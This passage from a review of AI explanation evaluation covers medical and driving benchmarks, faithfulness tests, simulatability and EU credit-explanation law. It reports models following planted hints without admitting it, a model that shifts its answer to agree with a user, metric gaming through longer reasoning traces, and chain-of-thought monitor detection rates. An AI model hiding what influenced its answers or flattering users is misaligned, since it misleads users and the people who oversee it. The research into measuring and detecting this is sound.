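Training for driving seems to reduce this knowledge. In four cases, Chembu and colleagues could compare a driving VLA with a general model built on the same language model, and the driving VLA scored 2 to 34 points lower. They attribute the drop to the rewards, and argue that it was largest where training tied the model's reasoning to recorded paths. If they are right, rewarding agreement between text and path weakens this knowledge, but four pairs are too few to be sure.

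Across the 13 models, answer accuracy had almost no correlation with the error of the planned path (−0.1). With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5, so the data don't rule out a moderate link. They do show that neither score can substitute for the other. UniDrive-VLA, for example, planned the most accurate paths but ranked seventh on the questions.

The benchmark also has 1,000 reference paths for altered scenes, such as one where a green light is changed to red. No driver's path could be recorded for these scenes because they never happened, so a language model and a set of rules generated the paths, and the researchers checked them for collisions. The tested models received the change as text and had to plan a path that took it into account. Most either overreacted or kept close to their original path, and some planned a short, generic path whatever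 the change was. Only WiseAD adjusted its path in proportion to the change, although it had answered just 39% of the questions correctly.

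## Medical rationales: matching the clinician and using the evidence

Researchers have made reference explanations for medical benchmarks from text that doctors write in their ordinary work. Some come from radiology reports, which describe what an X-ray shows and what it suggests. Others come from published reports of unusual cases, in which doctors explain how they reached the diagnosis. These doctors know far more about the subject than most crowdworkers do, but their explanations still give a clinician's reasons rather than a model's.

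### Explanations from X-ray reports

In *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathologies in Natural Language*, Kayser, Emde and colleagues (2022) built the MIMIC-NLE dataset by extracting 38,003 explanations from about 228,000 chest X-ray reports. A program identified which of 14 findings each sentence mentioned, and the researchers used phrases such as "compatible with" to find sentences that were likely to explain something. Twelve rules then separated diagnosis from evidence. For example, if a sentence mentions both pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid), the consolidation counts as evidence for the pneumonia. One of the researchers checked 100 of the explanations and found 92 correct.

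They scored models with BERTScore and a new evidence score, which is the share of explanations that cite exactly the same findings as the reference. A clinician also rated the references and three models' explanations for 50 X-rays, without knowing the source of each.

| Source of the explanation | Clinician's rating (1 to 5) | Evidence score | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' reports | 3.20 | | |
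| RATCHET | 2.90 | 74.7% | 77.6 |
| DPT | 2.66 | 74.9% | 77.3 |
| TieNet | 2.60 | 78.0% | 78.0 |

The clinician liked TieNet's explanations least, but TieNet came first on both automatic scores. The differences are small and only one clinician rated the explanations, so the order of the models is uncertain. Still, the scores were not useful for predicting which explanations an expert would prefer. Kayser and colleagues suggest that automatic scores give most words equal weight, even though a single wrong word about the location of a finding can make an explanation clinically wrong.

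The evidence score has a simpler flaw. *WeNLEX* (Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira, 2026) reports that about 77% of the references cite lung opacity, an area that looks whiter than it should. A model that always cited only lung opacity could therefore score up to 77% without looking at the X-ray. About 15% of the references contain no finding that the program recognises as evidence. Some of these give no specific evidence, such as "Findings most consistent with moderate pulmonary edema".

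The clinician also gave the references only a middling rating, mostly because of disagreement with the radiologist, which sometimes came from a lack of information about the patient. Some references describe a change since an earlier scan, which nobody can see in a single image. A model trained on them may learn to report such changes without having an earlier scan to compare.

Rio-Torto and colleagues argue that training on such references makes explanations plausible but not faithful. Their own system turns each explanation into an artificial X-ray and gives that image to the classifier. Training rewards explanations whose images produce the same prediction as the original X-ray and similar internal features. Like the input reconstruction test of Atanasova and colleagues, this favours explanations that lead to the same answer, but the classifier could still have used something else in the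 original image.

### Counting the clinician's reasons

In *MedCaseReasoning*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used published case reports, which give longer arguments. They started with 98,994 reports and kept those that discussed alternative diagnoses. Language models then split each report into a description of the patient, a list of the clinician's reasons and a final diagnosis, and filtered out poor cases. This left 14,489 cases, including 897 for testing. Four physicians reviewed 100 of the cases and judged that 93% of the reasoning steps were relevant and true to the report.

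A model reads the description, reasons about it and gives a diagnosis. An LLM judge then checks which of the clinician's reasons appear in the model's reasoning trace. For case i, let Rᵢ be the clinician's reasons and Tᵢ the model's. The score, called reasoning recall, is the average over N cases:

- Reasoning recall = (1/N) Σᵢ |Rᵢ ∩ Tᵢ| / |Rᵢ|

The judge itself seems reliable. A physician agreed with 84 of 89 of its decisions.

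The score cannot fall when a model adds a reason. A new reason may match one of the clinician's and raise the numerator, but the denominator depends only on the case report. In this invented case, the clinician gave four reasons:

| Trace | Reasons given | Clinician's reasons found | Recall | Share of reasons that match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 2 | 50% | 100% |
| Long | 12 | 3 | 75% | 25% |

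The long trace scores higher even if its other nine reasons are false. Across the tested models, longer traces had higher recall, with a correlation of 0.790. Longer traces may also contain better reasoning, but the score doesn't show whether a gain comes from better reasoning or from listing more possibilities.

Wu and colleagues chose recall because a case report may not list every good reason. But recall doesn't penalize a model for adding a bad reason, as one of their examples shows. A patient with Wilson disease, which makes copper build up in the body, developed psychosis after a liver transplant. The clinician diagnosed schizophrenia after ruling out three other causes. A fine-tuned model gave the same diagnosis and got full marks for ruling out the same three. But it also dismissed the possibility that the patient was rejecting the liver after missing doses of medication, because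 levels of the anti-rejection drug were low. Missed doses would lower those levels, so the result should have increased the suspicion.

In their October 2026 review, *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo recommend scoring completeness and correctness separately for this reason. They cite a benchmark of expert writing tasks on which models covered over two-thirds of the checklist items on average, but the best model scored only 33.4 out of 100 once the accuracy of what it wrote also counted.

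### References as teaching material

Clinicians' reasons have given the best results when used to train models. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on the reasons from about 13,000 cases. In the table, a model gets credit for a diagnosis if at least one of ten attempts is correct.

| Model | Recall | Correct diagnosis | Recall after fine-tuning | Correct diagnosis after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
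| MedReason-8B | 40.7% | 38.2% | 52.2% | 50.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.1% | 33.2% | 48.5% | 47.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 32.4% | 28.7% | 48.6% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.2% | 48.0% | | |
| OpenAI o3 | not available | 64.5% | | |

On average, correct diagnoses rose by 41% relative to the starting level, and recall rose by 29%. The paper's abstract swaps these two figures. MedReason-8B overtook DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model. All three models also improved on 302 difficult cases from a different journal, so they had learned more than the format of one dataset.

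The clinicians' reasons may not have produced the gain. Wu and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models only with the originals, not with models trained on the same cases and diagnoses without the reasons. Llama's correct diagnoses rose by almost half while its recall barely changed, so the model can't have improved mainly by giving more of the clinicians' reasons.

Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MedGuideX*, made a similar case with reasons from clinical guidelines. They converted 2,793 recommendations into small programs that take facts about a patient, such as age and kidney function, and return the recommended action. Running a program on an invented patient gives an answer and the conditions that led to it, and a language model writes out those conditions as an explanation. Training on these examples raised a 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MedCaseReasoning from 32.7% to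 41.4%. It also improved the model more than training on answers and explanations that a language model had written from the guideline text.

The trained model mentioned 62.8% of the clinicians' reasons, compared with 50.8% for GPT-5, but it diagnosed fewer cases correctly (41.4% against 55.0%). Two physicians compared the explanations for 30 cases that both models had diagnosed correctly. They judged the trained model's explanation more complete in 36 of 40 comparisons, though the researchers had selected cases in its favour.

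Shen and colleagues also changed one finding at a time in 100 new cases and tested whether the model's recommendation changed when it should. The trained model recommended the right action for both the original and the changed version in 51 cases, up from 35 before training. This shows that references can teach a model to respond to the relevant facts, at least when the references come from explicit rules and training includes examples in which the facts change. When the researchers added a reward for explanations that a language model judged consistent with the guidelines, average accuracy over four benchmarks fell from 58.9% to 56.2%.

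### Why doctors need correct content

Suppose the model in the liver case really had dismissed rejection because the drug levels were low. Its explanation would then be faithful, and an intervention test might confirm this by showing that changing the drug levels changes the model's conclusion. A doctor who believed the explanation could still overlook a failing liver. Catching the error requires comparing the explanation with medical knowledge, and a good reference makes that possible on thousands of cases.

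Doctors also have to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues and write their reasons in the medical record. An explanation used for these purposes has to be medically correct, whatever led the model to its answer. A false statement about a drug can harm a patient even if it didn't affect the model's answer.

References can also reveal omissions. An intervention test starts from what a model used or cited, so it won't show that the model should have warned about a dangerous drug combination. Jiang and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians wrote weighted criteria for five difficult scenarios. Models met 80–90% of the low-stakes criteria but only 32–42% of the most important safety criteria. The weights reveal a gap that a plain count of matching reasons would hide.

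These are strong reasons to keep reference scores in medicine, but they concern only the advice given in one case. A hospital also needs to know whether the model will respond properly when the next patient differs in one important respect, and a correct explanation of the first case does not show that it will.

### Removing the evidence a model cites

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all closed models, on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model had to list up to five reasoning steps and support every step with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then replaced one quoted passage at a time in the question with a redaction marker and asked the question again. This removed the evidence that each step cited, although they describe it as removing reasoning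 steps.

Removing a quotation changed the answer only 10–12% of the time. Afolabi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that many steps were written to justify an answer and did not produce it. They also report that removals corrected wrong answers more often than they spoiled right ones. That comparison is misleading, because it uses percentages of two groups of very different sizes:

| Model | Right at first | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers corrected | Average accuracy after removals |
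|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92 of 100 | 5%, or about 4.6 | 31%, or about 2.5 | 90% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86 of 100 | 11%, or about 9.5 | 14%, or about 2.0 | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89 of 100 | 9%, or about 8.0 | 22%, or about 2.4 | 84% |

For every model, accuracy fell because removing the cited evidence introduced more errors than it corrected. The models therefore made some use of that evidence. Some of the corrections may be luck, since a model that rates two options about equally likely will sometimes switch to the right one when asked again.

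The rate of changes may also be low because some questions repeat the information that the model cites. In one question, a baby boy has repeated bacterial infections, silver hair and unusual white blood cells, which point to a rare immune disorder. A model cited "recurrent bacterial infections", and the researchers redacted those words. But the next sentence still said that he had been in hospital several times because of bacterial infections, so the redaction removed almost no information.

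### Hints and human ratings

The hint test in the same study gave clearer results. Afolabi and colleagues added a line stating that one wrong option was correct. Claude chose that option 80% of the time, ChatGPT 74% and Gemini 85%. Accuracy fell from about 90% to between 13% and 26%, a drop far too large to be due to chance.

Claude mentioned using the hint in 51% of its explanations, and the other two never did. These counts come from a text search for phrases such as "based on the hint", which may have missed subtler admissions. An admission would have alerted a reader, but Claude followed the hint equally often whether or not it mentioned it (80% in both cases).

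The researchers also tried examples in which the right answer was always option B. The models didn't mention B's position, but they also hardly ever chose B when it was wrong, so this result doesn't show how honestly they would report a bias.

In the last part of the study, five physicians and ten laypeople rated the models' replies to 30 medical questions from an online forum. For medical accuracy, the physicians gave ChatGPT 4.03 out of 5, Claude 3.65 and Gemini 3.49. The laypeople rated all three favourably and saw little difference between them. When physicians found a ChatGPT reply more accurate or complete, laypeople tended to find it harder to understand.

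Afolabi and colleagues describe the physicians' ratings as measures of faithfulness, but the physicians saw only the text. The ratings do support using expert references, because physicians noticed differences in accuracy that laypeople missed.

### Why correct answers can look less faithful

Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a larger removal test. Six models answered 150 exam questions and named about five clinical concepts behind each answer. Bolla and colleagues then deleted each concept from the text and asked the question again, whereas Matton and colleagues had used a language model to write realistic changed questions. Only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer. The rate was 21.2% for correct answers and 39.8% for incorrect ones.

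Bolla and colleagues also asked each unedited question ten times and measured how often a model repeated the same answer. The more consistent a model was on a question, the less often a deletion changed its answer (correlation −0.466). They suggest that correct and consistent answers may come from shortcuts that models later justify in clinical language. That could be true, but two simpler causes would produce the same pattern.

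One problem with deleting findings one at a time is that evidence can be redundant. Suppose a model makes a diagnosis when the evidence totals at least 5 points, and each of five findings contributes 2. With all five findings, the total is 10. Deleting any one leaves 8, so the diagnosis stays the same and the test counts all five findings as unused. Deleting three leaves 4, and the diagnosis changes. The model used every finding, so an explanation that cited all five would be faithful, but it would score 0 out of 5.

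An easy exam question often contains several clues to the same diagnosis, while a hard one may depend on a single finding. A faithful model would then score lower on the easy questions, which it also answers correctly more often. Deletions did change more answers on hard questions. For the model MiniMax, the rate was 0.035 on easy questions and 0.382 on hard ones.

The other cause is chance. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an answer can change even when the question doesn't. Suppose deletions have no effect on a model. It always answers the same 80 of 100 questions correctly, and on the other 20 it picks at random between the right answer and a wrong one. On the first run, it gets 90 right and 10 wrong. When it is asked again with a concept deleted, about 5 of the 90 right answers change, or 6%, and about 5 of the 10 wrong ones, or 50%. Wrong answers therefore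 look far more "faithful" than right ones. All the changes also occur on questions the model answers inconsistently, which produces a strong negative correlation between measured faithfulness and consistency.

A control would be to ask the unedited question again and calculate, for each question:

- Effect of deletion = (share of deletions that change the answer) − (share of unedited reruns that change it)

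In the imaginary model, this difference is zero for both right and wrong answers. Bolla and colleagues describe no such control for their deletion test, although their ten unedited runs of every question would provide one. If the subtraction removed the gap between right and wrong answers, chance would explain the gap. If the gap remained, redundant evidence and shortcuts could still explain it.

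Their published averages allow a rough estimate of how often two runs give different answers. Let a be the average share of runs in which a model gives its most common answer to a question, and suppose it gives the same alternative in all other runs of that question. If all questions are equally uncertain, two runs differ with probability 2a(1 − a). If the model is uncertain on only a few questions, and chooses between two answers to those with equal probability, the average probability is 1 − a. The true rate is probably between these values, or somewhat higher if the model switches among three or more answers. The table also shows how often answers changed when Bolla and colleagues reworded the question without meaning to change any clinical detail.

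| Model | Consistency (a) | Changes expected by chance | Changes after rewording | Changes after deleting a concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 92% | 8–15% | 16% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 83% | 17–28% | 30% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 92% | 8–15% | 14% | 33% |
| MiniMax | 91% | 9–16% | 14% | 13% |
| MedGemma | 96% | 4–8% | 10% | 23% |
| OpenBioLLM | 73% | 27–39% | 51% | 28% |

For GLM-4.7, MiniMax and OpenBioLLM, deleting a cited concept changed the answer no more often than rewording did, and chance could account for all or most of the changes. For the other three models, deletion changed the answer more often than rewording did, by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, so some of the cited concepts did affect their answers.

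The estimate assumes that the deletion test used the same random setting as the repeated runs. It probably did, because *Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) used that setting for the same six models on 150 questions from the same exam. In that study, adding a patient description such as "45-year-old Black male" changed 20.3% of answers. This shows how easily the models' answers changed, but it doesn't measure chance alone, because some of the descriptions contradicted the case.

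In one of Bolla and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o-mini answered a question about a newborn with a heart defect and a cleft palate, and cited DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, as one of its reasons. The syndrome does not appear in the researchers' summary of the case, so it is unclear what they deleted. They still counted it as a cause because the answer changed after the deletion. One of three rewordings of the same question also changed the answer.

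The 23.3% figure could overestimate the share of cited concepts that the models used, because chance changes make unused concepts look used. It could also underestimate that share, because redundant evidence makes used concepts look unused. The comparison between right and wrong answers is even weaker evidence, because both problems bias it toward the result that Bolla and colleagues found.

### Removing many values at once

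Jiang and colleagues found only one clinical study, by Afolabi and colleagues, that tests faithfulness by removing evidence. They point out that removing a single step cannot distinguish an unnecessary step from a redundant one. They also conclude that MedR-Bench, a set of 1,453 cases with references from case reports, measures agreement with the references rather than whether the stated steps caused the answer. They recommend leaving faithfulness out of the score for the text and testing it in a companion study that changes the input.

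*Agentic LLM Reasoning in Pediatric Diabetes Outcome Prediction from Multimodal Medical Records* (Palacios, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that handles redundancy better. Its system, Cedar, uses a language model and 18 months of records to predict outcomes such as high blood pressure in children with diabetes. With each prediction, Cedar lists the values it relied on, such as a blood sugar result from a particular visit. Only 4 of the 70,246 listed values did not match the record.

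Masking one listed value at a time had little effect. Only 8% of the values in type 2 diabetes, and 5% in type 1, moved the predicted probability by 0.10 or more. More than nine in ten would therefore count as unused by the standard of the previous tests. But when the researchers masked the ten values that Cedar had ranked highest, the probability moved by 0.32 on average, compared with only 0.065 when they masked ten randomly chosen values from the same record.

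The difference from the random-value control shows that Cedar's top values mattered much more as a group than ordinary ones, but not that each of the ten mattered or that Cedar weighed them as its explanation claims. A list of ten values that a doctor considers important might have produced as large a difference.

Palacios and colleagues also found that Cedar could reach nearly the same predictions from the listed values alone. This result is less impressive because Cedar listed about 29 values per patient for type 2 diabetes. In a separate experiment, the same language model predicted almost as accurately from the recent history of the outcome as Cedar did from the whole record. For example, recent blood pressure readings and diagnoses are good predictors of whether a child will have high blood pressure. A long list of other values may therefore lead readers to overestimate how much evidence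 the prediction needed.

Two specialists then read Cedar's evidence and reasoning for 63 cases, without its predicted probability or the true outcome. One made the same prediction as Cedar in 92.1% of cases and the other in 88.9%, so by this measure the explanations were convincing and easy to follow. The researchers had chosen the 63 cases to include many errors, and Cedar was wrong in 31 of them. In 29 of those 31, at least one specialist made the same wrong prediction, and in 24 both did. Palacios and colleagues conclude that readers cannot detect Cedar's errors from its explanations alone. Many of the errors may have been hard to avoid, because Cedar mostly predicted that a child's condition would not change, and the records contained few signs that it would.

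## What oversight needs from an explanation

The specialists who read Cedar's explanations had to judge one prediction about one child. Other people who oversee AI systems have different questions, and answering each one depends on a different property of the explanation.

| Overseer | Question | Property | Score that measures it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician with one patient | Are these reasons medically sound? | Correctness of content | Match with an expert's reference |
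| Crash investigator | What caused the manoeuvre? | Faithfulness | Change in the car's path when one thing in the recording changes |
| Person refused credit | What was decisive? | Faithfulness | Change in the decision when a fact about the person changes |
| Developer | How will the model behave elsewhere? | Simulatability | Improvement in an observer's predictions |
| Team that monitors an AI agent | Is it doing something it shouldn't? | Monitorability | Detection rate and false alarm rate |

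The first three people care about a single case, but a benchmark score is an average over other cases. A clinician has no reference explanation for today's patient. A high score on past cases is a reason to take the model's explanation seriously, but the clinician still has to check it. An investigator can rerun the same version of the driving software on the crash recording with, for example, the pedestrian erased. The result is better evidence about the crash than any average, because a driving model can cite a truck in its explanation and still plan the same path when the truck is removed.

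Researchers often treat a chain of thought as an answer to all of these questions. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), an earlier version of the paper by Barez and colleagues, estimated that, among papers using chains of thought, 16 of 42 on medicine and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems presented the chain as a way to make the model interpretable.

### Predicting the model with and without its explanation

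The developer's question is the easiest to turn into a measurement. An observer reads a model's explanation of one answer and predicts its answers to related questions. Chen and colleagues did this for free-text explanations in 2023. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can. A reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too, and the explanation is precise if it does. Chen and colleagues had language models write the related questions, dropped those that the explanation did not settle, and calculated:

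- Precision = (questions where the reader predicts the model's answer) / (questions that the explanation settles)

On multi-step yes-or-no questions, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81–84%, and GPT-3.5's about 77%. When the researchers made a model justify the answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the measure does detect bad explanations. Precision had almost no correlation with plausibility. That result came from comparing four explanations of the same question, so a reader who picks the most convincing of several explanations predicts the model hardly any better. Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to please human raters may not make their explanations more useful for prediction.

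Precision has a weakness as a score, because a reader might have predicted many of the answers without the explanation. Mayne and colleagues therefore have each observer predict twice. Let A₀ be the share of correct predictions from the original question and answer alone, and A₁ the share when the observer also sees the explanation:

- Gain = A₁ − A₀
- Normalised gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

If an observer goes from 80% to 86%, the gain is 6 points. Only 20 points were available, so the normalised gain is 30%.

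Mayne and colleagues applied this to 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions. Most of the questions describe a real record, such as a patient who may have heart disease or an employee who may resign. The related question uses another real record that differs in at most two features, which avoids the odd sentences that word insertion produces. Five language models made the predictions. Explanations improved their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, depending on which model wrote the explanations. The normalised gain averaged 42.8% on diabetes records but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas. For between 5.8% and 15.1% of the pairs, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation.

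Some of those errors are unavoidable, because a model that answers partly at random will sometimes contradict any description of it. Mayne and colleagues estimated this effect by sampling many answers from two models. An observer who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would reach a normalised gain of 77.8%, while the model's explanations achieved 35.6%. Randomness therefore accounts for about a third of Qwen's shortfall from 100%, and about a seventh of Gemma-3-27B's.

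Mayne and colleagues also tested whether the gain depends on a model explaining itself, by replacing each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. For the GPT-5 models, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. They see this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of their own decisions. But about nine-tenths of the gain remained when a model from another family wrote the explanation. The observers probably learned mostly about the task itself, such as which symptoms suggest heart disease, and any competent model could have explained that.

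A high simulatability score therefore doesn't show that a model is reporting on itself. This may not matter to a developer who only wants to predict the model's answers, but it does matter when the model has an unusual reason that an outsider would not guess. An average over ordinary records will include few such cases. Mayne and colleagues warn that their score is an average and may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

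The predictors in that study were language models, and people may benefit less from the same text. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran the comparison with both human users and LLM judges, in a single domain. Mayne and colleagues describe their results as positive.

### Training explanations to predict behaviour

If an observer's success can be a score, it can also be a training goal. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, start from the hint test. Their method has four steps:

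1. Run the model on a question with a hint and on the same question without it.
2. Have a second language model, the simulator, read the reasoning from the run with the hint and predict the answer from the run without it.
3. If the prediction is wrong, have the first model rewrite its own reasoning to state the hint's influence, with up to ten attempts to make the simulator succeed.
4. Train the model towards the reasoning that led to correct predictions and away from the reasoning that did not.

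A model could game a simple acknowledgement rate by always claiming that the hint had swayed it. Hase and Potts guard against this with a score that combines recall, the share of influenced answers that the simulator catches, with specificity, the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly clears:

- Score = √(recall × specificity)

A simulator that correctly classifies 80% of the influenced answers and 95% of the others scores √(0.80 × 0.95), or 0.87. If the model attributes every answer to the hint, specificity is zero, so the score is zero too.

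Training raised this score for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On SNLI, the source of e-SNLI's sentence pairs, recall rose from 12% to 87% with fewer than 3% false alarms. The improvement carried over to hints not seen in training, so the model had learned more than stock phrases. Instructing models to be faithful worked much less well. Even with the best prompts and settings, they scored 25 to 35 points lower than the trained versions.

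In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut and adds that she thinks it wasn't. The model agrees with her both before and after training. Before training, its reasoning is that taking the doughnut was a minor matter. Afterwards, its reasoning is that eating it was inconsiderate and the answer should be "yes", followed by "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." A reference-matching score would penalise this poor moral argument, but a developer can learn from it that the model changes its answers to match its users' opinions. The training doesn't correct this, because it rewards the model only for disclosing what influenced it.

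The method works far less well without hints of this kind. Training another model, Qwen3-235B, on hints that argued against an option, for example by marking it as incorrect, raised the score only from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an option. Hase and Potts also trained gpt-oss-120b on ordinary related questions, such as the same question about a different substance, and the simulator's accuracy rose by about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, it rose because the model's answers became easier to predict even without the reasoning. A developer who reported only accuracy with the explanation would have mistaken this for better explanations, which is a good reason to report A₀ as well.

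Training on one kind of question also did not improve results on the other. A high score after such training is evidence about influences similar to those in training, so testers need to keep some kinds of hint out of the training data. Holding out hints will matter more as developers train for these properties directly, which *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) proposes.

### Monitorability

A team that monitors an AI agent needs to notice when the agent does something wrong, which doesn't require a full account of how it reached each decision. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as whether a monitor can use the chain of thought to determine if a model is taking dangerous actions. Whenever a harmful action requires reasoning, the chain has to contain the relevant part of that reasoning in a form the monitor can read. This requirement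 differs from faithfulness, because a chain could misdescribe how a model did a sum and still make it obvious that the model had copied the answer.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) tests how much the two can differ. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave three models maths problems that they had failed in ten out of ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer. The answers were whole numbers, which made lucky guesses unlikely, so a model that got a problem right had almost certainly used the clue. The 131 clues ranged from a plain statement of the answer to puzzles that a model could solve only by writing out its reasoning.

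METR then graded the chains by two standards. The strict one requires the model to acknowledge the clue. The relaxed one also accepts a chain that shows every major step from the clue to the answer. Suppose the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The chain misstates where the numbers came from, so it fails the strict standard, but it shows the whole calculation, so it passes the relaxed one.

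Even with complex clues, the models were not reliably faithful by the strict standard. They were almost always faithful by the relaxed standard when they needed to write out their reasoning to use the clue. METR found three possible failures in 21,272 such runs. This fits Lanham and colleagues' finding that models rely more on a chain of thought when a task is hard to do without one.

METR also measured detection directly by giving OpenAI's o3 model the problem, the chain of thought and the answer, but not the clue, and asking whether the tested model had used one. o3 detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of the runs without one. When the clues were so simple that the models needed no written reasoning to use them, o3 still detected about 99% of the runs that used one, although many of those chains never mentioned the clue.

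These rates are excellent, but if the behaviour were rare, most flags would be false alarms. Suppose 10 of 10,000 runs use a clue. The detector would catch all or nearly all of them, but also flag about 380 runs that did not use one. A team could manage this with a second check, such as rerunning the flagged cases without the suspected clue.

There is also reason to expect lower rates elsewhere. The models could not solve METR's problems, so they had no real derivation to give for a correct answer, and a careful reader can notice that it is missing. When gender swayed GPT-3.5's choice of a nurse, explanations could omit it without leaving a visible gap, because either applicant was a reasonable choice. METR's result supports monitoring for behaviour that takes visible work, such as decoding a clue, but detecting an undisclosed preference requires a test that changes the input. METR also used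 an unnatural prompt, because the models often ignored the clues without it.

### What people do with explanations

Simulators and detectors stand in for human readers, and trials with people are less encouraging. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested 85 doctors and medical students, who each judged 80 chest X-rays. For every image, an AI system suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Participants saw the suggestion alone, with a heatmap, with a text explanation, or with both. The text came from a model trained on the MIMIC-NLE references. Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was factually correct.

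The four conditions did not differ significantly when averaged over all cases. But when the AI was wrong, participants who saw only the text were 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both text and heatmap, and 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only the heatmap. Participants still liked text best. About 78% ranked it first or second of the four, and they estimated that the system with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both used the same classifier.

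Explanations that the radiologists rated as more accurate helped when the AI's suggestion was right but did harm when it was wrong. Participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with a wrong suggestion when it came with a relatively accurate explanation than when it came with none. An explanation can correctly describe a shadow on the lung but attribute it to the wrong disease, and the correct details make the diagnosis more convincing. A score that checks only whether the statements are true would reward these misleading explanations, and a benchmark that leaves out wrong answers would not include them.

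Text and heatmap together did best when the explanation's quality matched that of the advice, at 6.3 points above no explanation. Kayser and colleagues suggest that people can check the two kinds of explanation against each other.

A more faithful explanation does not automatically help either. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use "correctness" for what this report calls faithfulness. They showed 200 people wavy lines that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. There was no real AI, so the researchers knew the exact rule: a peak at one place in the line meant class A, and a valley there meant class B. The rest of the line was random, with its own peaks and valleys. The researchers shifted a highlight so that it overlapped with the place that mattered by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted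 20 more classifications without feedback.

| Overlap of the highlight | Average accuracy (chance is 50%) | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Going from 70% to 85% made a meaningful difference to accuracy, but going from 55% to 70% did not, and the result for the last step was inconclusive. With perfect highlights, some people predicted very well while others stayed near chance. At the two lower levels, nobody exceeded 75%. Developers who raise a faithfulness score from poor to mediocre may therefore be making an improvement that no user will notice.

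Even with perfect highlights, only about a quarter of the participants could name the pattern. Some who predicted well named the wrong one, so people too can predict well without understanding. Participants' ratings of the explanations matched how well they predicted only when the highlights were perfect, so satisfaction surveys are least reliable when the explanations are bad. Baer and colleagues made the task abstract to exclude subject knowledge and isolate the effect of the explanation. People who know a subject may do better or may notice when a highlight is in the wrong place.

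### What the law requires

European law has begun to specify what a person refused credit needs from an explanation. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit as insufficient. She asked how the assessment worked. According to the judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union in Case C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information she received, including a score, showed that her credit was very good, although the actual profiling had led to the refusal. The Austrian court that referred the case saw clear signs that the information was false.

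This is an unfaithful explanation with real consequences. The customer couldn't have detected it from the text alone and knew only because the refusal contradicted it. The Austrian court asked whether she had a right to verify what the company told her, and warned that without one the right to information would be "meaningless and useless". To allow such a check, an expert appointed by the court had proposed that the company disclose its formula, the values assigned to her, and the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers.

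According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of its ruling, a company that assesses credit automatically must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person assessed can understand which of their personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it. It could be appropriate to tell the person to what extent different data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show it to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

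The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation. A letter could match what an experienced loan officer would have written, earn a perfect reference-matching score, and still not be faithful. The suggestion about different data amounts to an intervention test on one person's case, but redundant evidence can make the result misleading, as it does in medical tests. If a recent move and a late payment are each enough for a refusal, a lender that changed one fact at a time could report that neither was decisive. An honest answer would be that both facts counted and that only changing both would have helped the applicant.

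National courts are still deciding how much a lender has to disclose. In June 2026, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court held that the general economic statistics a credit bureau feeds into its algorithm are not, on their own, personal data, and overturned an order to hand them over (PPC Land, *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules*). A person might then learn which of their details counted without being able to reproduce the score.

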